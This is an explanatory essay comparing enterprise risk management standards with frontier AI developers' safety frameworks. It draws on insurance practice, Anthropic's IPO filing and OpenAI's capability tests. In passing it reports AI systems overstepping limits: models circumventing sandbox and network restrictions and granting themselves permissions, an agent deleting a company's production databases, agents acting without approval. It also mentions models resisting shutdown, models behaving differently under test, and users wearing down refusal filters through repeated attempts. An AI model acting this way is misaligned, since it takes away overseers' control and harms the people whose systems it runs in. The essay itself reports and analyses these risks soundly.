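# Enterprise risk management and AI safety: what each lacks, and why it matters for frontier AI

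## What are enterprise risk management and AI safety, and who says there is a gap between them?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the organisation-wide process a company uses to find, rate, treat and report the risks to its objectives. In practice it usually means a list of risks (the risk register), a named owner for each entry and a regular report to the board. AI safety is the research and company practice aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, whether the harm comes from people misusing a system or from the system's own behaviour. Much of it concerns the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the developers who train them.

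Since about 2023, a fairly small group of researchers has argued that enterprise risk management and AI safety are too disconnected from each other. They say that companies developed their risk methods before general-purpose AI existed, and that those methods miss much of what is new about it. They also say that AI developers have created their own tests and safeguards and made little use of enterprise risk management.

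### A supplier failure, step by step

*Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is a common outline of enterprise risk management. It is a short set of guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO does not offer it as a basis for certification. ISO says a third edition has reached the committee draft stage.

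A hypothetical firm makes washing machines and buys every control board from one factory. Before looking at any particular risk, the firm settles the context (what it is trying to achieve) and the criteria (how much risk it will take to achieve it). Its objective is to keep retailers supplied. Its directors decide to accept no more than a 5% chance, in any one year, of losing more than two weeks' production, a limit called a risk tolerance.

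The next step is identification, in which the purchasing manager lists what could stop the boards from arriving: a flood, a fire, the supplier's bankruptcy, or a bad batch. The flood goes into the register with her name beside it.

Risk analysis estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be. The supplier's factory has flooded twice in twenty years, which suggests a chance of about 10% a year, and each flood closed it for eight weeks. The washing-machine firm holds three weeks of stock, so another such flood would lose it five weeks of production, or £3 million at £600,000 a week.

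In the evaluation step the firm compares the result with the limit it set at the start. A 10% chance of losing five weeks is worse than a 5% chance of losing more than two, so the firm has to act or else reconsider its objectives. (ISO allows for the second choice too.)

Treatment means choosing what to do about a risk. ISO's options are to drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through contracts or insurance, knowingly keep it, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. Insurance would repay the £3 million but would not put machines in shops, so the firm signs a second supplier that can take over within four weeks. The firm holds three weeks of stock, so a flood would now interrupt supply to shops for at most one week.

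Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. The firm would now lose more than two weeks only if both suppliers failed together. If each has a 10% chance of flooding in a year and the floods are independent, the chance that both flood in the same year is 1%. But if the two factories stand on the same river, the chance could be close to 10% again, and the treatment has reduced the risk much less than it appears to in the register.

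After the contract is signed, the firm monitors the suppliers' finances and late deliveries, checks the quality of the second supplier's boards (ISO warns that a treatment can introduce new risks), and reports the results to its managers. ISO describes the process as iterative, though diagrams tend to show it as a sequence.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, has a narrower definition. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it for people who draft safety standards, and it defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

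Suppose one of the washing machines catches fire. Under the first definition, the fire matters through its effect on the firm's objectives, so the risk register may list it as the cost of a recall, lawsuits and lost sales. Under the second, the harm is a burned hand and a ruined kitchen, whether or not the owner complains. Insurance reduces only the first risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers only measures that reduce harm from AI and leaves out transferring or accepting risk, both of which count as treatment under ISO 31000.

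The definitions also differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under ISO 31000, the organisation specifies the amount and type of risk it may take. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. Unlike ISO 31000, it also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designers should first remove the hazard from the product, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions, because guards fail and people ignore instructions.

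ISO 31000 does take some account of people outside the organisation. It asks organisations to look beyond economic considerations when they choose how to treat a risk, and to weigh their obligations and the views of the people affected. A company can also adopt "nobody gets hurt" as an objective, and then the two definitions nearly coincide for that part of its business. But the company has to choose that objective itself, because the standard does not set it.

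Roughly, ERM covers anything that could upset a company's plans, while safety engineering aims to prevent accidents. An airline relies on both. Its risk committee may list fuel prices, a pilots' strike and a crash in the same risk register. The engineers who design its aircraft work out which combinations of failed parts and human mistakes could cause a crash, and change the design until it meets a safety goal. Nuclear engineers do much the same with reactors. A nuclear operator could have an excellent risk register and a badly designed reactor, or the reverse.

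Critics of the AI companies borrow from both traditions and do not always say which one they mean. For example, Malcolm Murray, a risk specialist at the non-profit SaferAI, recommended borrowing from ERM, finance, cybersecurity and environmental protection in a guest essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025). He thought slow-changing industries such as nuclear power were probably the wrong place to look. Two months earlier, he had co-authored *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. The two positions are compatible, since a slow-changing industry may still organise its work in a useful way. But "AI companies lack established risk management" could mean that they have no internal auditors, which is a complaint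 from ERM, or that they cannot say how probable a catastrophe is, which is a complaint from safety engineering, and the two complaints need separate evidence.

### What a developer's safety framework does

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the core of a framework as a set of thresholds at which a model's capabilities may call for more scrutiny, more safeguards or both.

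The developer first names a danger, for example that a model might help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. It then runs model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The framework includes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stated safeguards apply. These might include filters on dangerous answers, tighter security against theft of the model, or release only to a few vetted customers. If the developer cannot put adequate safeguards in place, it is supposed to hold the model back.

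Some of this testing is older than the frameworks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, early access to GPT-4 and Claude. The group tested whether the models could replicate and acquire resources autonomously.

Frameworks also specify who makes decisions. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found that Anthropic's framework at the time gave the final decision on some measures to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who had to share their plans with the board. OpenAI's framework assigned the work to a Safety Advisory Group and oversight to a board committee.

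The two fields use "evaluation" differently. In ISO's terms, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with the limit the company has set. A "model evaluation" is a test, which belongs one step earlier, in the analysis. Murray complains in AI Frontiers that AI developers have merely relabelled risk assessment as "evaluations" and "red-teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its weak points). This criticism seems hasty, because a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is a measurement that the older practice did not include. Koessler and Schuett tell companies to use such tests alongside the borrowed techniques.

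The capability threshold is the more important mismatch. It serves the same purpose as the washing-machine firm's risk tolerance, but the firm's limit specified losses and their probability, whereas a capability threshold specifies what a model can do. To translate a capability into losses and their probability, someone has to estimate who would use it, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow. Much of the dispute is about whether developers should make that estimate, and whether anyone can.

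### How the argument developed

Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published their review in July 2023. They selected ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, all of which can deal with risks to society as well as to a business. They wrote that risk professionals in other industries would find the techniques obvious, and that the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They also cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed at least somewhat that AI companies should assess risks before deployment.

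Later that year the first safety frameworks appeared under the name "responsible scaling policies", and a sharper criticism followed, aimed at their capability thresholds. A policy might require new safeguards once a model could help most biology graduates build a weapon, without explaining why the threshold is most graduates rather than a tenth of them. Unless the policy states the probability and severity of harm, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer set the threshold sensibly or whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. Defenders mostly conceded that the policies were insufficient, but replied that voluntary commitments would make stronger regulation easier to pass later.

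Governments then gave the frameworks official standing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Samsung Electronics, each promised to publish one. The UK government reported that the frameworks would set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and that in the most extreme case the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) show that more organisations joined later. "Intolerable" is close to the language of Guide 51, but most of the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues later examined set their limits as levels of performance or capability.

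In February 2025, Campos and colleagues argued that current approaches often lack the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries, and they proposed a full framework to supply it. In an essay that April, Murray wrote that AI risk practice was "evolving in a vacuum", and he blamed engineers who start from the technology and never write out a whole scenario of harm. In his view, developers will underestimate the risk if they ignore what a criminal stands to gain, and may overestimate it if they forget how slowly society changes.

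The two most systematic works came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a group at the University of Oxford, and its collaborators. The memo of October 2025 compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, its AI-specific companion ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and a standard for medical devices. Ziosi and colleagues chose these five companies because their frameworks were among the oldest, and compared each element in turn, from allocating responsibility to treating risk. They found that the frameworks often leave out what "risk" means and why thresholds are set where they are. They also found that the standards are abstract and weren't written with frontier AI in mind, and that ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The comparison is limited to documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

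The open-problems paper of February 2026 is a literature review. Ziosi and colleagues take its outline from ISO 31000 and most of its substance from Guide 51, and they say so, which makes the paper clearer than most about which tradition it draws from. For each stage from planning to mitigation, they list unresolved problems and sort them by cause: scientists disagree on the answer, AI practice conflicts with or challenges established risk management, or companies do poorly what everyone agrees they should do. The sorting is useful because only the last group is plainly a failure of companies to apply what is known. The paper proposes no solutions, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list of problems in some area may just mean that nobody has studied it much.

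### Who is making the case

These works share people and institutions.

| Work | Date | Authors | Of whom at SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and Schuett, review of techniques | July 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| Campos and colleagues, proposed framework | February 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| Murray's essay in AI Frontiers | April 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| Ziosi and colleagues, Oxford memo | October 2025 | 23 | 3 |
| Ziosi and colleagues, open-problems paper | February 2026 | 29 | 3 |

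Seven people co-wrote both Oxford papers. Siméon Campos, first author of the SaferAI framework, also co-wrote the memo, and his co-authors on the framework, Henry Papadatos and Murray, co-wrote the open-problems paper. Murray led research on ERM and internal audit at the advisory firm Gartner before he joined SaferAI, according to TRENDS Group's short biography, *Malcolm Murray*. GovAI, Koessler and Schuett's institute, lists him as an affiliate in its own *Malcolm Murray*. SaferAI also grades the companies' frameworks.

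The five publications are therefore not five independent findings, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Anyone can compare the standards with the frameworks, and most contributors to the two Oxford papers work elsewhere. The evidence cited for the gap is also less firm than it may appear. In the open-problems paper, Ziosi and colleagues write that emerging AI safety practices are not fully aligned with established risk management and may even undermine it, and they cite two works from 2023. One is a review by Koessler and Schuett, who assumed that companies already used some of the techniques and said they expected gaps, which was a reasonable guess at the time but not a finding.

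Some sources outside this circle also discuss the problem, but the two below address only one side of the argument. A July 2026 article from GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, warns companies against listing AI in their risk registers as just another category, because it affects all the other categories at once. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* attributes the strain on risk management to ambiguity about what the risks are and a lack of settled standards for measuring them. Both articles are about organisations using their existing risk management to cope with AI, so neither is evidence that AI developers have neglected enterprise risk management.

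### Two claims to test

The argument therefore splits into two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The first claim is that ERM, as companies now practise it, misses important features of AI systems. ISO 31000 is almost too general to have this fault, since it tells companies to identify their risks and does not exclude any on paper. The claim can be tested on the tools companies use to carry out the steps: risk registers, records of past losses, a single owner for each risk, and periodic review. If those tools catch AI failures in time with only ordinary adjustments, the claim is wrong.

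The second claim is that AI developers leave out parts of established risk practice, and that this makes severe harm more likely. Supporting it requires evidence that those parts are actually missing, not just present under another name, and that they reduce harm in the industries that already use them. If stated risk tolerances do little good in other industries, for example, an AI developer may be no more dangerous for lacking one.

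## What does enterprise risk management miss in AI systems?

Suppose the washing-machine firm now buys an AI agent, a model that can act through other software as well as write text, to answer customers' questions and issue refunds. The firm can list the agent in its risk register, name an owner and set a date for the next review, much as it did for the flood. For the flood, those steps relied on assumptions that nobody needed to state. The firm knew what a control board was for and who supplied it. Little would change between reviews, the loss the firm cared about was its own, and the river would not respond to anything the firm did.

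Murray's essay in AI Frontiers lists four traits that, in his view, no other single field of risk management shares. AI risk changes quickly, it usually involves an adversary, it is broad (from harmful images to biological weapons), and much of the harm falls on society. An appendix to the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a more technical list of how AI differs from ordinary software. According to NIST, training data may be out of date or may not match the setting where people use the system. Large pre-trained models can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and testers may struggle to decide what to test. Most of these are differences of degree. For example, financial markets also move quickly, and cybersecurity also involves adversaries.

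### What the system is for

A product designer normally starts from an intended use. The designer of a washing machine, for example, can list the likely misuses, such as a child climbing into the drum, and guard against them. Ziosi and colleagues note in their open-problems paper that NIST's framework likewise asks organisations to record why they are developing an AI system and where it will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot answer briefly, because one customer uses the model to draft refund emails, another to check shipping contracts, and a third to write letters that trick pensioners into revealing their passwords.

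Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, its connected tools and the systems around it. They also say most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. But they classify this problem as poor implementation, which seems right because safety standards already call for companies to consider foreseeable misuse.

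A deployer can limit what an AI system does enough to know roughly what could go wrong. A washing-machine firm, for example, can restrict its agent to the firm's own orders and to refunds under £50. The system's developer can't set such limits for every customer without giving up the generality it sells.

Misclassification is a more ordinary danger. If the firm labels the agent "customer-service software, low risk", the agent will get checks suited to an online contact form, even though it can move money. Ziosi and colleagues raise this problem for classification schemes generally, and warn that some companies may manipulate the categories to avoid stricter rules.

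### Who supplies it and who uses it

The firm could easily distinguish the factory that made the control boards from the customers who bought the machines. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, are meant to distinguish similarly between producers, providers and customers of AI, but these roles can overlap. Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) is also partly a producer.

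Suppose the firm fine-tunes its agent on old complaints and connects it to the payment system through a third company's software, and the agent then refunds the wrong people. The developer, the software company and the firm could each assume that the risk belongs in someone else's register. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard method for listing such dependencies or dividing the responsibility, although some have proposed an "AI bill of materials", similar to a parts list. They consider this a real challenge to established risk management.

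It also weakens a common risk treatment, adding a second supplier. A second chatbot vendor may use the same underlying model as the first, and the firm may have no way to find out. A fault in that model could then affect both vendors.

### Reviews, owners and past losses

Murray points out that a new model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete every few months. The deployer may not choose when this happens, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the deployer's risk register may then describe a model it no longer uses.

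Some failures happen too fast for any review to stop them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The agent had used an access token with too many permissions. Companies have restricted their employees' permissions for decades, and doing the same for the agent would probably have prevented this loss.

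Annual review is also more a habit than a principle, since ISO 31000 describes an iterative process. The firm can review the agent whenever the vendor changes the model or someone gives it a new permission. Giving each risk a single owner is even easier to defend. Murray wants AI companies to copy banks, where one person tracks each type of risk and the owners meet regularly as a committee. He says naming owners this way is not yet standard practice in AI.

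The lack of past loss records is harder to fix. The firm could estimate the chance of a flood from the factory's history, but it has no such history for its agent, and a year of good behaviour from one model is weak evidence about the next. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers also have few past claims from which to price losses caused by AI.

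### Failures that respond to controls

People who misuse AI look for ways around its safeguards, unlike natural hazards such as floods. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of requests for help with fraud. If 100 people try once each, about ten succeed. One person who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Someone who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts. A risk register entry of "filter in place, risk reduced by 90%" is therefore correct for casual users but greatly overstates the protection against anyone determined to get through.

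This problem also arises in theft and fraud, which ERM already covers. Murray recommends FAIR, a cybersecurity framework that rates the attacker and the defences separately, so that a company can ask what happens when a more capable attacker appears. That seems a reasonable fix for misuse by people.

A company's controls may fail against the AI agent it is trying to use, a risk that theft and fraud only partly resemble. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that models had been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software) and granting themselves permissions. Companies have some practice supervising untrustworthy employees, who could do the same, but less with an agent that works at machine speed and may behave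 differently when tested.

### Losses that the firm never pays

Murray's fourth trait is the externality, a harm that falls on people outside the company. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the victims bear most of the harm. Courts and regulators can make the developer pay for some of it through damages and fines, but only up to what the developer owns. Shareholders of a company worth $1 billion lose at most $1 billion, whether the harm comes to $2 billion or $2 trillion.

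Risk-bearing capacity, a standard technique in enterprise risk management, sets how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Ziosi and colleagues cite it alongside a stricter principle from safety work, under which a company must reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer that used only risk-bearing capacity would have no reason to treat a disaster that ruins the company and kills a million people as worse than one that only ruins the company.

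### The likelihood-and-impact matrix

Many companies rank the risks in their registers with a likelihood-and-impact matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of impact along the other, and a rating or colour in each cell. A very simple one might have two bands on each side, with cut-offs at 10% a year and $100 million. A risk below both cut-offs rates low, one above only one cut-off rates medium, and one above both rates high.

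| Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $90 million | $8.1 million | Low |
| 11% | $10 million | $1.1 million | Medium |
| 3% | $120 million | $3.6 million | Medium |

The risk with by far the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating, because it falls just short of both cut-offs. A manager who worked down the list by colour would spend money on the $1.1 million risk before looking at the $8.1 million one.

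Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows how general this problem is. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. It can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse outcomes are rarer. The risks in the table follow that pattern, and a list of AI risks usually will too, because wrong answers happen every day, expensive lawsuits happen occasionally, and a catastrophe has not happened so far.

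More bands would separate these particular risks, but the same reversal can occur at the new boundaries. Expected loss is also not the only consideration, since a company might survive ten losses of $10 million but not one of $90 million. That makes the low rating for the $90 million risk even harder to defend. Listing the estimates side by side, as the table does, avoids the reversal and takes no extra work.

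The open-ended top band is the larger flaw for frontier AI. "Over $100 million" covers both the $120 million loss and a pandemic that kills a million people. US regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million, which puts the pandemic's cost at $10 trillion. The bottom band for likelihood is nearly as wide, since "under 10%" covers both a 3% chance of the loss and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the pandemic. The pandemic's expected cost is then $10 billion a year, nearly 2,800 times that of the loss, but both risks fall in the same cell.

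Ending the impact scale at losses that would bankrupt the company is almost sensible for ERM, because larger losses would leave the company no worse off. Anyone who wants to count public harm can easily add bands up to the trillions, but someone would then have to estimate the likelihood of a harm that has never happened.

### What organisations do in practice

Direct evidence of how companies handle AI risk is limited. Soon after the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether "organizations are sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks", and 62% disagreed or strongly disagreed. The panellists were academics and practitioners selected by the organisers, and they gave opinions about organisations in general, so the result doesn't measure what companies do. It is also more than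 two years old. The panellists disagreed about the cause, too. David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation said that most of the risks, such as poor data governance, are not specific to AI.

Newer figures mostly measure adoption. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan of more than 1,000 leaders of commercial specialty contractors. In the survey, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025, and cost estimating was the most common use. These results suggest that many small firms now have AI use to manage, but they don't show whether the firms are managing it.

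Bloomberg Law's article states that most AI risk assessments cover intended uses that go wrong, such as a biased hiring tool, while fewer consider a system that acts on its own. The article doesn't count how many assessments do either, and its advice is for companies reviewing their insurance. Still, a risk register that begins with a product's intended use would probably have this gap.

### What insurers exclude and cover

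Insurers have money at stake, so their policies show how they view the risk. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered AI-related losses by default. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that these policies were written with human decisions and conventional products in mind.

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the US market, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for advertising injury, and another applies to products and finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* shows that the definition includes any learning system that is trained on data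 and can create content or responses. This is so broad that a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise ordinary job might find a later claim excluded.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no state filing records for these exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Each filing lets an insurer use the exclusion in one state, so an insurer filing in forty states would presumably count forty times. The count doesn't show how many policies contain the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that this might not be known until customers renew.

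The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, and over the customer's own AI policies and procedures. A company with this exclusion could therefore have no cover if it is sued for managing AI risk badly.

Cyber insurance has moved the other way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though often only up to a low limit. A company with $5 million of cover might get $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for intrusions, so if a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent exposes customer data, there may be no break-in to trigger the policy.

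The law firm Stewarts writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a company attacked by someone else's agent may well be able to claim on its cyber policy, because typical wording covers unauthorised access by anyone or anything. The agent's operator is in a weaker position, the firm says, because its cyber policy won't automatically cover damage to others, and its professional cover generally requires a claimant to allege that the operator did something wrong.

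Reuters reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL now also sell specialist policies for specific failures such as false outputs. Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy from January 2027 that covers agents which exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law mentions one type of new policy that covers only a "declared and scheduled" model, so it offers little protection if the vendor replaces that model.

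The exclusions show that insurers find AI losses hard to price, but not that the losses will be large. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal that insurers might refuse a customer altogether if they had no exclusion to use. Cyber risk went through a similar period of silent cover and exclusions before a specialist market developed.

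Insurers may find it harder to get used to shared models. Infosecurity Magazine cites an Aon executive who said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims that all trace back to an error by one AI provider. An insurer might cover 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If the customers all use one model and have their losses at the same time, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but an ordinary insurer could not survive paying $10 billion in one year.

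### One developer's risks, as told to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The prospectus is an unusually good test of whether a company's own list of risks can cover harm to everyone else, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against a stated benefit to humanity. In ISO 31000's terms, the public's interests are already among the company's objectives.

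Anthropic's IPO filing does discuss harm to the public. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist shutdown, and misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also concedes that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The filing also covers government surveillance and economic disruption, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

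The filing, however, tends to treat that harm as a cost to the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that failing to manage AI safety could hurt its brand, business, financial condition and results. This is Chakravorti's main complaint in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). He compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" saying who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

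That proposal is better than some of his examples. He says the prospectus omits the harms to a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and to a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Neither case obviously involves Anthropic, and securities law requires a prospectus to inform investors. CBS News notes that long lists of risks are normal in these filings, so the number of pages is weak evidence of how seriously managers take any one risk. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the filing closely, formed nearly the opposite impression from the headlines, arguing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

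The passages on insurance in Anthropic's IPO filing show most clearly where investors' losses end and the public's continue. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's statement that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports the filing's disclosure that insurance did not fully pay for even a far smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CBS News puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. If one of its models contributed to the $10 trillion pandemic in the earlier example, the victims would recover only about a tenth of their losses even if a court gave them the whole company at that price, and in practice they would recover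 far less because the shares would be worth very little by then.

Investors could ask for more than the law requires, but Angelo Calvello, a columnist for Institutional Investor, thinks few do. He says they check for bias and privacy problems but have no category for a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend. He suggests asking who outside the company can verify its controls, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a deployment. This is one experienced investor's impression, not a survey result, and his questions could apply to almost any hazardous business.

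### Adding AI to the existing system

A risk manager could accept most of these criticisms and still reply that ERM can expand to cover AI, as it did for cyber risk. The company would add AI categories to its risk register, review them more often and train its auditors. Several publications already help with this.

| Publication | What it is | What it adds for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for an AI management system, against which an outside body can certify a company | Defined roles, a set of controls, and an assessment of effects on individuals and society |
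| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance that adapts ISO 31000 to AI | AI-specific sources of risk, and a wide list of people to consider |
| COSO and Deloitte, *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | A guide to applying a widely used ERM framework to AI | A way to connect AI projects to strategy, board oversight and reporting |

COSO is a group of US accounting and auditing bodies whose ERM framework many large companies follow. Its 2021 guide predates ChatGPT, so it is more useful for deciding who reports to whom than for anticipating what an AI agent might do with a payment system. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the most valuable of the three additions, because it requires a company to consider harm to other people even when it costs the company nothing. ISO/IEC 23894 supports this by listing affected communities and society at large among the stakeholders.

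This deals with most of what could plausibly go wrong at the washing-machine firm, and it takes only ordinary adjustments. The firm would record that it is both a customer of the model's developer and a provider to its own buyers. It would consider what happens to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and give them a person to call. It would cap refunds, log every payment, require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, and make sure someone can switch the agent off, even on weekends. The main exception is a fault in a model that many companies share, which no single deployer can do much about.

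The two AI standards are less useful to a frontier developer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that both mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. A frontier developer can't set limits to suit each use of its model, because it doesn't know most of the ways its customers will use it. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer could assess its model's effects on society, conclude that a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a pandemic was acceptable, and still be certified.

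## What does AI safety work provide that risk standards lack?

A risk manager could follow every step of ISO 31000 and still not know how to assess what a new AI model can do. Under the standard, she analyses each risk with the best information available and chooses the technique herself. AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms have spent the past few years working out techniques for assessing AI models.

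In their October 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues found practices in the companies' safety frameworks that general risk standards rarely or never mention, though they direct much of their criticism at the companies.

| Practice | Frameworks that include it | Coverage in general standards |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs of a dangerous ability that trigger deeper tests | Microsoft, Anthropic | Missing from Guide 51's otherwise detailed guidance on risk analysis |
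| Tests of a model with added tools | Google | New to standards on AI risk |
| Stress tests by third parties | OpenAI | Rare |
| Channels for reporting serious incidents | Microsoft, Anthropic | Not explicit in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or Guide 51 |

The general risk standards lack outside testing and incident reporting, but some older industries already have them. Independent laboratories test washing machines, and airlines have reported accidents to regulators for decades.

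Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. These cards are better evidence of what companies do, although Ziosi and colleagues note in the open-problems paper that companies adopt such documents unevenly. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which usually compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card is OpenAI's account of its own product, though it includes summaries of tests by outsiders.

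### Finding out what a model can do

Capability elicitation is the attempt to draw out everything an AI model can do, so that a test doesn't understate the danger. An engineer can test a washing machine at the load printed on its label, but an AI model has no stated limit to test at. Its performance depends heavily on the instructions, time and software tools it gets, so a low score may just mean that the tester gave up early.

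In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser through previously unreported flaws. It gave the model web access, the browser's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's security experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester who only typed questions into a chat window would probably have concluded that the model was far less dangerous.

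Refusals can hide a model's ability too. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well under OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This figure is deliberately pessimistic, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong, but it is more useful to anyone worried that a user will find a way to stop the model refusing.

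OpenAI describes even these results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

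### Deciding when to test harder

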